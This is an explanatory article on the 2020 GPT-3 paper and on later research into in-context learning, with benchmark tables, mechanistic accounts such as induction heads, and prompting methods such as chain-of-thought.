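# How the GPT-3 paper shaped research on in-context learning and prompting

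## What did the GPT-3 paper do, and what was new in it?

In May 2020, Tom Brown, Benjamin Mann and 29 others, nearly all of them at the company OpenAI, published *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*. The paper introduced GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters. The researchers tested GPT-3 on dozens of language tasks without training it for any of them. They wrote each task into the model's input text, often with some worked examples, and took the model's continuation of that text as its answer. They called this in-context learning. People do much the same thing today when they type a request into a chatbot.

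### From fine-tuning to prompts

A language model estimates how likely each possible next piece of text is, given the text before it. The pieces are called tokens, and in GPT-3 a token averages about 0.7 of a word. Radford, Wu and colleagues, in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, the 2019 paper on GPT-3's predecessor GPT-2, wrote the idea as a product. For a text x that consists of the tokens s₁ to sₙ,

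p(x) = p(s₁) × p(s₂ | s₁) × … × p(sₙ | s₁, …, sₙ₋₁)

where the upright bar means "given". In training, the model predicts the next token over and over in a huge body of text, and an algorithm adjusts its parameters (also called weights, the numbers that determine its output) to make the correct token more probable. To produce text, a program picks a likely next token, adds it to the input and repeats.

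Before 2020, the usual way to get a language model to translate or answer quiz questions was fine-tuning. Researchers took a model that had already been trained on general text, a stage known as pre-training, and changed its weights by training it again on labelled examples of a single task, typically thousands to hundreds of thousands of them. The resulting model was often very good at that task, but each new task needed a new dataset and another round of training.

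Brown and colleagues had other objections to fine-tuning besides its cost. A large model trained on a narrow dataset can learn accidental regularities in the data, so that its benchmark score overstates its skill at the underlying task. People can also usually manage a new language task after one instruction or a couple of examples, and the researchers wanted systems with the same flexibility.

Their alternative relies on skills that a model learns by predicting ordinary text. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) gives the example of translation. GPT-2's training data includes web pages with passages in two languages, and a model that can translate will predict the next word of such passages better. Pre-training therefore rewards some skill at translation, although nobody set that as a goal. A user can draw on that skill with a prompt whose most likely continuation is the right answer.

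Brown and colleagues described GPT-3's training and use as two loops. The outer loop is pre-training, which changes the weights and gives the model a broad set of skills. The inner loop, which they called "in-context learning", runs while the model processes one prompt, with the weights fixed. They deliberately left open whether the model learns a new task during the inner loop or only recognises one from its training data.

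### Zero-shot, one-shot and few-shot

The paper divides in-context learning into three settings by the number of demonstrations in the prompt, written K. A demonstration is an example input with its correct answer. In the zero-shot setting, K is 0 and the model receives only an instruction in plain language. In the one-shot setting, it receives the instruction and one demonstration. In the few-shot setting, it receives as many demonstrations as fit in the input, typically 10 to 100. Here is a short translation task in all three settings, with only three demonstrations in the last one to save space.

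Zero-shot:

```
Translate English to French.
the red house =
```

One-shot:

```
Translate English to French.
good morning = bonjour
the red house =
```

Few-shot:

```
Translate English to French.
good morning = bonjour
my brother = mon frère
a glass of water = un verre d'eau
the red house =
```

In all three cases, the intended continuation is "la maison rouge". The model's weights stay the same throughout, and the demonstrations affect its output only while they are in the prompt.

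The tests did not follow these definitions exactly. For translation, the one-shot and few-shot prompts used sentence pairs joined by an equals sign, while the zero-shot prompt asked for the translation in a question. A difference between a zero-shot and a one-shot score can therefore reflect the wording of the prompt as well as the added example. *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (2021) also points out that GPT-3's "zero-shot" prompts for two reading tests, DROP and SQuADv2, contained examples in the form of other questions about the same passage, with their answers.

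Brown and colleagues included a one-shot setting because they thought it closest to the way people often receive a task. Someone who hires workers online to write a dataset, for example, will usually show them one example. They called zero-shot "unfairly hard" in some cases because the instruction can be ambiguous, as when a request for a table of world records in the 200-metre dash doesn't specify what the table should look like. They highlighted the few-shot scores but regarded one-shot, and sometimes zero-shot, as the fairest comparison with human performance.

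### The experiment

OpenAI trained eight models of the same general design, ranging from 125 million to 175 billion parameters. The largest, GPT-3 proper, was ten times the size of any earlier language model, except for "sparse" models, which use only a fraction of their parameters at a time. Each model trained on 300 billion tokens, mostly from filtered web pages, with some books and Wikipedia, and could take in at most 2,048 tokens at once. The instruction, demonstrations and question all had to fit within that limit, which is why K, the number of demonstrations, rarely went above 100.

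The authors then ran the models on the tasks in all three settings, with no weight updates. For few-shot tests they drew the demonstrations at random from the task's own training set. On multiple-choice questions they compared the probabilities that the model assigned to the possible answers, and on open questions they let it write an answer and scored the text. (How they settled on K and on the prompts, and how much of the test material had leaked into the training data, later became matters of dispute.)

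The table gives GPT-3's percentage accuracy on four of the tests. The first three consist of factual questions that the model must answer from memory. In LAMBADA, it must supply the last word of a passage. The final column shows the best earlier result that Brown and colleagues listed for a system that could not look anything up.

| Test | Zero-shot | One-shot | Few-shot | Earlier best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
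| TriviaQA | 64.3 | 68.0 | 71.2 | 60.5 |
| Natural Questions | 14.6 | 23.0 | 29.9 | 36.6 |
| WebQuestions | 14.4 | 25.3 | 41.5 | 44.7 |
| LAMBADA | 76.2 | 72.5 | 86.4 | 68.0 |

GPT-3 did especially well on TriviaQA. With no demonstrations, it beat the fine-tuned models that answered without searching documents, and with one demonstration it matched the 68.0% scored by a fine-tuned system that could search 21 million documents. On Natural Questions, demonstrations doubled GPT-3's score, but it still did much worse than a fine-tuned model with 11 billion parameters, about a sixteenth of its size. The authors suggested that Natural Questions requires very fine detail from Wikipedia and that the style of its questions differs from most of GPT-3's training data.

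LAMBADA is an odd case because giving the model one example lowered its accuracy. The task is to predict the last word of a passage, but nothing tells an ordinary language model that the passage must end there, so it may predict a sensible word that continues the sentence. The paper therefore recast the passages as fill-in-the-blank exercises. With several examples in this format, accuracy was ten points higher than zero-shot, but with only one it was almost four points lower. The paper suggests that the model may need several examples to recognise the pattern. However, the zero-shot prompt did not use blanks, so the change in format may also have contributed to the drop.

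On some tasks GPT-3 did hardly better than guessing. In WiC, the model must judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3's few-shot score was 49.4%, where guessing gives 50%, and Brown and colleagues tried several phrasings of the question without getting a good result. In ANLI, the model must judge whether a statement follows from a passage, conflicts with it, or neither, so guessing gives about 33%. GPT-3 scored 36.8%, 34.0% and 40.2% on the three rounds. Each round has only 1,000 to 1,200 questions, so the 34.0% could be luck, but the 40.2% is too high for that. Both tasks require comparing two pieces of text, and Brown and colleagues suspected, but did not test, that processing text strictly from left to right puts a model at a disadvantage on such tasks.

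On some other tasks, the model did well but the demonstrations added almost nothing. On the Winograd schemas, puzzles about what a pronoun refers to, GPT-3 scored 88.3% with no examples, 89.7% with one and 88.6% with several. A high few-shot score therefore doesn't prove that the examples helped, and readers need to compare it with the zero-shot score.

### Does the gain grow with size?

Larger models did better in every setting, which surprised few people who had followed the field. The paper's central claim concerns the gap between zero-shot and few-shot performance, which Brown and colleagues reported "often grows" with the size of the model. They took this as a possible sign that larger models are better at using what is in the prompt.

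The effect was most dramatic on LAMBADA. Going from zero-shot to few-shot, with fill-in-the-blank examples, cut the smallest model's accuracy from 42.7% to 22.0% but raised the largest model's from 76.2% to 86.4%. The paper also tested the effect with a new task, in which the model had to restore a word that had stray symbols between its letters. GPT-3 restored 8% of the words with no demonstrations, 45% with one and 67% with a hundred, and accuracy rose faster with the number of demonstrations in large models than in small ones. The average over 42 benchmarks followed the same pattern, although the paper warned against treating that average as a rigorous measure.

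Larger models often gained more from demonstrations, but not on every task. On HellaSwag, where the model picks the most plausible ending to a story or a set of instructions, few-shot prompting barely changed the scores of the smallest model (−0.2 points) or the largest (+0.4). On Natural Questions, it raised the smallest model's score from 0.64 to 1.72% and the largest model's from 14.6 to 29.9%. The largest model gained about fourteen times as much in percentage points but less as a ratio, since its score doubled while the smallest model's nearly tripled. A model that knows few of the answers can't raise its score much by understanding the question better, so part of the widening gap may come from knowledge rather than greater skill at learning from examples. The symbol-removal task is better evidence of that skill, because it requires little factual knowledge and GPT-3 mostly failed at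 it without demonstrations.

### What GPT-2 had already done

These ideas predate GPT-3. In February 2019, OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* announced GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, and reported surprising results on several tasks without fine-tuning, "simply by prompting the trained model in the right way".

In the accompanying paper, Radford and colleagues got GPT-2 to summarize news articles by adding "TL;DR:" (internet shorthand for "too long; didn't read") after the text. Removing this hint lowered the quality score by 6.4 points, though even with it the summaries barely beat three sentences picked at random from the article. For translation, they gave the model pairs of English and French sentences joined by an equals sign, followed by an English sentence and an equals sign with nothing after it. For Natural Questions, they put sample questions and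 answers first, and GPT-2 got 4.1% right. The translation and question-answering prompts are few-shot in the GPT-3 paper's terminology, but Radford and colleagues called all of these "zero-shot" because the model's weights did not change.

They in turn credited earlier work by McCann and colleagues, who in 2018 had trained a single model on many tasks phrased in ordinary language, though with labelled data. Brown and colleagues acknowledged both sources, as well as research on meta-learning, or learning to learn, which had long used an inner and an outer loop. They judged that GPT-2 had done the same thing "with much more limited results and no systematic study".

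The GPT-3 paper named its settings by the number of demonstrations in the prompt, separately from whether the model's weights were updated. It compared the three settings, zero-shot, one-shot and few-shot, across many tasks and eight model sizes, and it worked at a larger scale than earlier research. The names did not fully displace older usage. *Deep Learning for Physicists*, written six years later, still defines zero-shot learning as performing tasks not explicitly encountered in training, a definition based on the training data, not the prompt.

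Scale may explain only part of GPT-3's improvement over GPT-2, though it usually gets all the credit. GPT-3 has more than a hundred times as many parameters as GPT-2, and its few-shot score on Natural Questions was seven times as high. But the GPT-3 paper also includes a model with 1.3 billion parameters, slightly smaller than GPT-2, which scored 9.7%, over twice GPT-2's score. The comparison is rough because the two teams did not use identical tests, but it suggests that newer training data, longer training and room for more demonstrations account for some of the improvement.

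### Who did what

Much of Tom Brown's part in the GPT-3 paper was the engineering that made a model of this size possible, although the citation "Brown et al." can make in-context learning look like his idea. According to the paper's statement of contributions, he was among the seven people who built the large-scale models and the infrastructure to train them, and among the four who ran the pre-training experiments. He also helped to program the test tasks and write the paper, and is one of four authors marked as equal contributors.

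Alec Radford, the first author of the GPT-2 paper, "originally demonstrated few-shot learning occurs in language models", according to the GPT-3 paper's contributions statement. Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish predicted that a giant model would continue to improve, and they showed the paper's central claim, that larger models learn faster from the prompt. Dario Amodei designed and led the research.

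### A term that narrowed

The term "in-context learning" caught on, but its meaning shifted somewhat. Brown and colleagues had defined it broadly, as a model continuing from an instruction, some demonstrations or both. In *Nested Learning*, Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues (2025) observe that this definition would suit a language model with any architecture and training objective. Later work, they write, formalised the term in a way that described only Transformers (the type of neural network behind GPT-3) trained to predict the next token. In their view, researchers have therefore studied the general phenomenon relatively little. They use the term broadly, for any case in which a model adapts to and learns from a given context.

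The 2020 paper already gave some basis for the narrower sense. Brown and colleagues worded their definition generally, but every model they tested was a Transformer trained to predict the next token. They chose this type because generating text and computing probabilities with it is simple, and they named few-shot learning in other kinds of model as a promising direction for future research.

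## Do models learn a task from the prompt, or recognise one they know?

Brown and colleagues left open whether GPT-3 learns tasks from its prompts or only recognises them, and described a spectrum of possibilities. At one end, the training data contains examples just like the demonstrations. Further along, the model has already learned the task in another format, or has learned a general task such as question answering and adapts to a particular style of it. At the far end, it learns an entirely new skill from the prompt. They thought GPT-3's position might vary by task. Translation clearly had to be learned in pre-training, while unscrambling words and defining nonsense words seemed likely to be learned from the prompt.

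The answer affects what prompting can do. If demonstrations only help a model find a task it already knows, no prompt will get it to do an unfamiliar one. In that case, incorrect demonstrations may also work almost as well as correct ones, which researchers can test.

### Wrong labels in the demonstrations

Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) replaced the correct answers in prompt demonstrations with answers picked at random from the possible ones in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*. They used 26 datasets of classification and multiple-choice questions, with 16 demonstrations in each prompt. Across six language models, from 774 million parameters up to GPT-3, scores mostly fell by only 0 to 5 percentage points.

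On a yes-or-no question, random labels are right about half the time. Min and colleagues therefore also tested two of the models with demonstrations in which every label was wrong. In three of four comparisons, these demonstrations kept between 92% and 100% of the improvement that correct ones gave. In the fourth, GPT-J lost nearly ten points on classification but still did better than with no demonstrations.

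Other changes lowered scores more. When the researchers swapped the input texts for random sentences from an unrelated source, scores fell by 3 to 16 points in most of the set-ups they tried. Replacing the labels with random English words lowered them by 5 to 16 points when the model had to predict the label from the text. Prompts that listed only inputs or only labels did about as badly as prompts with no demonstrations, or worse. Demonstrations therefore seemed to help by showing the kind of text to expect, the set of possible answers and the format. Min and colleagues concluded that models do not learn new tasks from a prompt if "learning" means picking up the link between inputs and labels, but that they do if the word is used more loosely to include adapting to the format. This agrees with Reynolds and McDonell's earlier proposal that demonstrations locate a task the model already knows.

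Some results were far from the averages. GPT-J, for example, lost nearly 14 points on a dataset of financial news. Min and colleagues also ran GPT-3 on only six of the 26 datasets because of the cost. Finally, random labels are a fairly weak test, since they contain no consistent rule that a model could follow instead of its own.

In *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently*, Jerry Wei and colleagues (2023) tested whether models learn a task from the prompt by flipping the labels. They labelled every positive review in the prompt "negative" and every negative one "positive". They scored the answers against the true labels, so a model that followed the demonstrations perfectly would get 0%, and a model that ignored them would keep its usual score.

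When the labels in the prompt were flipped, small models barely changed their answers. The original GPT-3 models, including the one with 175 billion parameters, fell to about 50% accuracy against the correct labels, which is no better than guessing. A later OpenAI model, text-davinci-002, fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, so it gave the flipped answer most of the time. Google's PaLM models fell as low as 31%. The pairing of inputs and labels therefore affected GPT-3 enough to cancel its prior knowledge but not to replace it, while some other models followed the new rule.

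Wei and colleagues attributed the difference to size. This is hard to establish from the OpenAI models, because OpenAI had not published the sizes of the later ones, and Wei and colleagues counted even the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 as "small" because it behaved like a small model. The PaLM results are better evidence, since those models differ only in size. Training also matters, as a second set of PaLM models showed. Google had fine-tuned these on many tasks phrased as instructions, and they never did worse than random guessing, even when all the labels were flipped.

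### Measuring recognition and learning separately

With ordinary demonstrations, a model can use both its knowledge of a familiar task and the particular pairings of inputs and labels in the prompt. In *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023) tried to separate the two, calling the first "task recognition" and the second "task learning". They compared three kinds of prompt on 16 classification datasets, using models from the GPT-3 family and Meta's LLaMA and OPT families.

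| Labels in the demonstrations | What the model can use | Effect of larger models and more demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Recognition and learning | Scores tend to rise |
| Random | Recognition only | Scores stay roughly flat |
| Arbitrary symbols, such as 0 and 1 | Learning only | Scores rise, steeply in the largest models |

Pan and colleagues reassigned the symbols at random for every prompt to stop the models from relying on any association a symbol might already have. They also removed the wording that described the task.

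Even the smallest GPT-3 model, with 350 million parameters, could recognise a task, beating chance by about ten points with only eight randomly labelled demonstrations. Learning a task from the prompt required a larger model. Extra demonstrations with arbitrary symbols as labels did not help small models, but with just 16 such demonstrations, the largest GPT-3 and OPT models did as well as they did with correct, meaningful labels. Together with the flipped-label results, this suggests that GPT-3 can learn what a meaningless label stands for but has trouble giving a new meaning to a word it knows.

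How much the large models learned is debatable. A model that can already tell positive reviews from negative ones only has to work out which symbol goes with which group, and with two groups there are only two possible pairings. Pan and colleagues acknowledged that a model might be matching the demonstrations to concepts from pre-training, which would make what they called "learning" an advanced kind of recognition. The gains were also smaller on the harder task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. A result from Wei and colleagues is harder to explain as recognition. They found that sufficiently large models could sort inputs by a linear mathematical rule when the labels were arbitrary, and the groups in that task were not everyday categories.

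### Inference over possible tasks

These experiments measure what goes in and what comes out. Researchers have also proposed several accounts of what happens in between.

One treats the model as if it were weighing up which task it faces. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) developed this idea in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*. Documents tend to stick to a subject and a style, so a model that works out what a document is about will predict the rest of it better. The same habit would let it work out what the demonstrations in a prompt have in common. In its general form, the prediction is an average over possible tasks:

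p(answer | prompt) = Σ p(answer | task, query) × p(task | demonstrations)

The sum runs over all tasks that have some probability under the model. The last term is each task's weight, which is proportional to how common the task was to begin with multiplied by how well it fits the demonstrations.

Suppose the only possible tasks are doubling a number, with a prior probability of 0.7, and squaring it, with a prior probability of 0.3. The demonstration 2 → 4 fits both equally well, so those probabilities don't change. For the query 3, the answer 6 therefore has a probability of 0.7 and the answer 9 has 0.3. A second demonstration, 1 → 2, rules out squaring and raises the probability of 6 to 1.

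Xie and colleagues tested the idea on small networks and artificial text. Both Transformers and LSTMs, an older type of network, learned from demonstrations in the prompt. The experiments also reproduced some oddities of large models, including sensitivity to the order of the examples and cases where zero-shot beat few-shot. In *The Learnability of In-Context Learning*, Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023) used mathematical analysis to reach a compatible conclusion, that in-context learning is more about identifying a task than learning it.

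The account offers a natural explanation for the random-label results. If nearly every task the model knows pairs reviews with sensible labels, then film reviews next to the words "positive" and "negative" will point to sentiment analysis even if the labels are assigned at random.

### Gradient descent inside the model

Gradient descent, the standard way to train a neural network, measures the error on some examples and moves the weights a small step in the direction that reduces it. In *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent*, von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022) showed that a Transformer layer can carry out the equivalent of such a step while it processes a prompt. The layer's own weights stay fixed, and the step applies to a much smaller model that exists only in the computation.

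Take the demonstrations (1, 2) and (2, 4) and the query 3, and let the small model be y = wx, with w starting at zero. The error is half the squared difference between wx and y, averaged over the two examples:

L(w) = ½ × [½(w × 1 − 2)² + ½(w × 2 − 4)²]

At w = 0, the slope of this error is −(1 × 2 + 2 × 4)/2 = −5. With a step size of 0.4, gradient descent moves w from 0 to 0 + 0.4 × 5 = 2. The prediction for the query is 2 × 3 = 6.

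Linear attention, a simplified form of the operation that Transformers use to combine information from different positions, arrives at the same number by another route. It multiplies the query by each demonstration's input to see how strongly they match, uses the results to weight the demonstrations' answers, and adds them up:

(0.4/2) × [(3 × 1) × 2 + (3 × 2) × 4] = 0.2 × (6 + 24) = 6

The two calculations contain the same products in a different order, so they agree for any demonstrations. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) added a proof that, when a single layer of this kind is trained on random linear problems, one such step is the best solution it can learn.

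The example also shows how fragile this method can be. The step size of 0.4 gives exactly the right weight because it suits inputs of about this size. With the demonstrations (10, 20) and (20, 40), the rule would be the same, but the step would take w to 200 instead of 2. Von Oswald and colleagues note that training can tune the step size to the problems a model sees, and a fixed value tuned this way will fail on inputs of a very different size.

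A construction like this proves that Transformers can learn from a prompt, since w could have been any number. It doesn't establish whether GPT-3 does so, because the proofs concern simplified attention and numerical problems, whereas GPT-3 has 96 more complicated layers that OpenAI trained on text.

### Attention heads

A third line of work looks for the parts of a trained model responsible for in-context learning. The main candidates are attention heads, the components of a Transformer that fetch information from earlier tokens. One kind, the induction head, finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts that the same token will follow it again. If a text has mentioned Marta Okafor once, an induction head makes "Okafor" more likely the next time "Marta" appears.

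Olsson, Elhage and colleagues argued in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) that induction heads are the main mechanism behind in-context learning. In small models, they found that these heads appeared during training when the models got better at using context, and that removing the heads undid some of the improvement. Their co-authors included Benjamin Mann, Tom Henighan and Amanda Askell, who had all worked on the GPT-3 paper.

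Yin and Steinhardt (2025) challenged this in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* They compared induction heads with function vector heads, which other researchers had discovered more recently. The output of function vector heads contains a compact representation of the task, called a function vector. Researchers can extract this vector from one set of prompts and add it to the model's computation on another set. In most models, this restores much of the accuracy lost when the labels in the demonstrations are shuffled.

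Yin and Steinhardt disabled induction heads and function vector heads separately in 12 models and measured accuracy on 19 tasks with ten demonstrations each. Some heads behave partly like both types, so Yin and Steinhardt also ran a version of the experiment that left those heads intact. In that version, disabling induction heads in models with more than a billion parameters reduced accuracy about as little as disabling random heads, whereas disabling function vector heads reduced it a lot. They attribute most of the disagreement with earlier work by Olsson and colleagues to a difference in measurement. Olsson and colleagues measured how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th, and by that measure induction heads matter more than function vector heads in all but the smallest models.

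Induction heads may still have a role in training, since they appear early and many function vector heads start out as induction heads. The largest model in the study had 7 billion parameters, one twenty-fifth as many as GPT-3, though the gap between the two types of head grew with model size.

### Which accounts compete?

The three accounts could all be true of one model because they describe different things. The Bayesian account describes which predictions a model should make given the evidence, the gradient descent account describes a procedure for arriving at predictions, and the attention-head account describes the parts that carry out a procedure. In the doubling example, the Bayesian average and the gradient step both gave 6, so the answer alone doesn't show which one produced it.

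Researchers have proposed both induction heads and function vector heads as the main cause of in-context learning, so these two explanations compete. The idea that models pick from a list of known tasks also competes with the idea that they fit a new rule. This second pair can be told apart when the rule in the prompt was never in the training data, a case Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) studied in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*.

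Researchers trained small two-layer Transformers on sequences from a fixed set of random sources. Each source had its own table giving the probability that each of ten symbols follows another. A model could memorise the tables and use the start of a sequence to identify its source, or it could count how often each symbol had followed another in the sequence. Identifying the source requires less of the sequence but fails on a new source. Models trained on few sources learned to identify them, while those trained on many learned to count, which also worked on sources they had never seen. With an intermediate number of sources, some models first learned to count and later switched to identifying sources. The researchers traced the two methods to separate circuits.

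So the same kind of network can recognise a known task or learn a new one, depending on how varied its training data is. This fits Brown and colleagues' guess that GPT-3's behaviour varied by task, although nobody has traced such circuits in GPT-3 itself. *Illusion or Algorithm?* (Niu and colleagues, 2025) also found that in-context learning is more than memorisation of the training text but less than an independent symbolic algorithm.

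In Gibson and colleagues' models, an induction head did the counting, while the identifying circuit built a compact representation of the source, rather like a function vector. Gibson and colleagues also found that a circuit of the identifying type can handle new sources under some conditions. We therefore can't conclude that large models mostly recognise tasks just because they depend on function vector heads.

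### Does it meet a definition of learning?

In *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*, de Wynter (2025) started with a formal definition, under which a system has learned a task if its error stays low on new inputs, including inputs from a different distribution than its examples. In-context learning can meet this definition in principle, and de Wynter tested how well it does in practice.

The study tested four models (GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Mixtral 8x7B and Phi-3.5 MoE) on nine tasks built from artificial strings, mazes and the like, so that knowledge of ordinary language would help little. The prompts contained up to 100 demonstrations, and each model made 1.89 million predictions. De Wynter deliberately mislabelled 5% of the data, so a model that had learned the true rule could score at most 95%.

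Averaged over the models, the best prompt reached 94% accuracy at spotting a fixed pattern in a string, 63% at checking a route through a maze and 16% at adding up vending-machine transactions. More demonstrations helped, and the best averages often came with 50 to 100. When de Wynter replaced the instructions with random words, accuracy started low but came close to its level with the real instructions when there were enough demonstrations, so the models must have been getting the task largely from the demonstrations. Accuracy dropped as the test inputs grew less like the demonstrations, most steeply for prompts that had the model write out its reasoning, even though these gave the best results on several tasks.

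De Wynter concluded that in-context learning is a form of learning, though not a robust one. But the definition is demanding. Even simple conventional classifiers, which everyone agrees are learners, did worse on shifted inputs in all but one of the tasks where de Wynter tried them. The classifiers beat the language models' average on some tasks, but they had trained on 2,000 examples, while prompts contained at most 100. The study tested four language models from 2023 and 2024. It left out reasoning models, which de Wynter expected to do better but still be brittle.

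*Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) compared the two methods on artificial languages. Fine-tuning did better on new strings of the same kind as the examples, but the methods did equally well on strings of a different kind, so trouble with inputs unlike the examples may not be specific to prompting.

Ozelim and Zenil (2026) tested newer and larger models in *Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference*. They listed all 86 million valid programs up to a certain length in a tiny programming language, then showed models some inputs and outputs of a hidden program. The complete list let them calculate the exact Bayesian average, with programs as the possible tasks and more weight on shorter ones. Models answered up to 92% of the queries correctly. But in 45 of the 46 cases where the researchers could see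 a model's probabilities, those probabilities were further from the exact ones than if every next symbol had been treated as equally likely. Larger models were right more often, but their probabilities were no closer to the exact ones. After seeing more evidence, the models also changed a right answer to a wrong one about once for every two times they changed a wrong answer to a right one, compared with once for every nine in the exact calculation.

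A high few-shot score is therefore poor evidence that a model is doing Bayesian inference. However, the mismatch does not rule out the Bayesian account, because the models were told only that one fixed program had produced the examples and may have started from different assumptions about which programs were likely. Ozelim and Zenil have not yet run the test with a prompt that fully describes the language and its probabilities.

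## How did prompting become a field of research?

OpenAI kept GPT-3's weights private and offered the model through an API, an interface that takes a prompt and returns a continuation. Fine-tuning a model of that size would have been very expensive in any case, so outside researchers mainly experimented with the input. The GPT-3 paper had left much about the input's effect unexplored. Brown and colleagues systematically varied the number of demonstrations, but they picked the demonstrations at random and did not systematically compare wordings.

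Much of the early experimenting with prompts happened outside universities. *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models* (Reynolds and McDonell, 2021) reports that techniques spread through blogs and social media among users of the API and of AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that ran on GPT-3. In 2020, some of these users got GPT-3 to solve maths problems by guiding it through the steps in a dialogue. Research papers followed, and the search for better prompts became known as prompt engineering. A 2024 survey of the field listed more than 50 techniques for text prompts alone.

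### Better wording

Reynolds and McDonell kept the GPT-3 paper's French-to-English translation test and its zero-shot and few-shot settings, but changed the wording of the prompt. Their simplest version used only the names of the two languages and a colon:

```
French: la maison rouge
English:
```

They tried it on Babbage and Curie, two of the smaller GPT-3 models in the API, and compared it with prompts in the style of the GPT-3 paper. The scores are in BLEU, which measures, from 0 to 100, how closely a translation matches a human one.

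| Prompt | Babbage | Curie |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 paper's style, zero-shot | 15.9 | 18.7 |
| GPT-3 paper's style, 10 demonstrations | 25.1 | 27.9 |
| Colon, zero-shot | 23.5 | 33.3 |
| Colon, one demonstration | 18.0 | 27.6 |
| Colon, 10 demonstrations | 24.1 | 33.4 |
| "Masterful French translator", zero-shot | 26.5 | 32.9 |

On Curie, the colon prompt with no demonstrations outperformed the GPT-3 paper's prompt style with ten. On Babbage, the colon prompt did slightly worse than the ten-demonstration prompt, but another zero-shot prompt, which described a "masterful French translator" translating flawlessly, did better than both.

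This doesn't prove that zero-shot prompts beat the best few-shot prompts. With 64 demonstrations, the GPT-3 paper had reported scores of 36.4 and 38.3 for the two models that Reynolds and McDonell took to be Babbage and Curie, both higher than any score in the table. Reynolds and McDonell couldn't repeat that test because of API limits. Their one-shot scores were also seven to ten points below the published ones, and they could only guess why. They tested only one task. The effect of wording is clearer, since better wording raised Curie's zero-shot score more than adding ten demonstrations did.

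Reynolds and McDonell noticed that the original zero-shot prompt often produced no translation at all, only another French sentence or a row of blanks. They therefore advised writing prompts that make every unwanted continuation implausible. Either a long list of demonstrations or a clear layout does this. A single demonstration could make the results worse, because the model sometimes treated it as the start of a story to continue.

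### Better demonstrations

In *What Makes Good In-Context Examples for GPT-3?*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2021) kept the few-shot format but changed how they chose the demonstrations. They first showed that the choice matters. GPT-3's accuracy at judging whether film reviews were positive ranged from 86.9% to 95.8% across five random sets of demonstrations.

Researchers then chose demonstrations to suit each question. A smaller language model, RoBERTa, converted every question in the training set into a list of numbers, so that questions with similar meanings had similar lists. For each test question, a program found the training questions with the closest lists and put them in the prompt with their answers. On Natural Questions, GPT-3 scored 41.6% with 64 demonstrations chosen this way, compared with 28.6% with 64 random ones. It also beat the fine-tuned model that had outperformed it in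 the original paper, which scored 36.6%.

The method needs far more labelled data than the term "few-shot" suggests. The program picked the 64 demonstrations in each prompt from 79,000 labelled questions, and scores rose with the size of this pool. Some demonstrations also gave away the answer. One test question asked which garden was the model for the Mughal Gardens at India's presidential palace, and the prompt included nearly the same question with the answer "The Persian style of architecture". But copying the answer to the most similar training question scored only 24.0%, so GPT-3 must have been doing more than copying.

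A rival line of research used prompts to train small models. In *It's Not Just Size That Matters*, Schick and Schütze (2020) phrased tasks as fill-in-the-blank texts and fine-tuned a model with 223 million parameters on 32 labelled examples per task, plus unlabelled examples. The model averaged 74.0 on SuperGLUE, a set of eight language tasks, while GPT-3 averaged 71.8 with 32 examples in its prompt.

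### Chain-of-thought prompting

GPT-3-style prompts worked poorly on problems that take several steps. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) kept the few-shot format but added the reasoning to each demonstration. (Jason Wei, the first author, is not the Jerry Wei of the flipped-label experiments.) Earlier researchers had trained models to write out their steps, which required a large set of worked solutions, whereas Wei and colleagues wrote eight and put them in the prompt.

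Here is a shortened version of their opening example, first in the standard format:

```
Problem: Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3. How many has he now?
Answer: The answer is 11.

Problem: A cafeteria had 23 apples, used 20 and bought 6. How many has it now?
Answer:
```

The chain-of-thought version differs only in the answer to the first problem:

```
Problem: Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3 balls each. How many balls does he have now?
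Answer: Two cans of 3 make 6 balls. 5 + 6 = 11. The answer is 11.
```

Problem: A cafeteria had 23 apples, used 20 and bought 6. How many has it now?
Answer:
```

In the paper's example, the model incorrectly answers 27 when given the standard prompt. When given the chain-of-thought prompt, it writes that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and gives the correct answer, 9.

The main test was GSM8K, a set of school-level maths word problems. The table shows the percentage of problems each model solved when given eight demonstrations.

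| Model | Answers only | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 6.7 billion parameters | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| GPT-3, 175 billion | 15.6 | 46.9 |
| PaLM, 8 billion | 4.9 | 4.1 |
| PaLM, 62 billion | 9.6 | 29.9 |
| PaLM, 540 billion | 17.9 | 56.9 |

PaLM's 56.9% was slightly better than the previous record of 55%, set by a GPT-3 model that researchers had fine-tuned on such problems and combined with a second model to check its answers. The "GPT-3" models in the table differ slightly from those in the 2020 paper. The largest is text-davinci-002, and Wei and colleagues presumed that all of them were InstructGPT models, which OpenAI had fine-tuned to follow instructions.

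Wei and colleagues concluded that chain-of-thought prompting only helps models with around 100 billion parameters. Their own results suggest a lower threshold for some models, since the 62-billion-parameter PaLM tripled its score. Small models wrote fluent but illogical steps and often did worse than when they answered directly. The benefit also depended on the task. The largest GPT-3 model's score fell from 90.9% to 88.8% on problems that needed a single operation, and from 79.5% to 73.5% on a test of common sense.

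Reynolds and McDonell had already suggested why writing out steps might help. A model that answers immediately must fit all the work into the computation for one token. If it writes down intermediate results first, it can use them as input for later steps, much as a person uses scratch paper.

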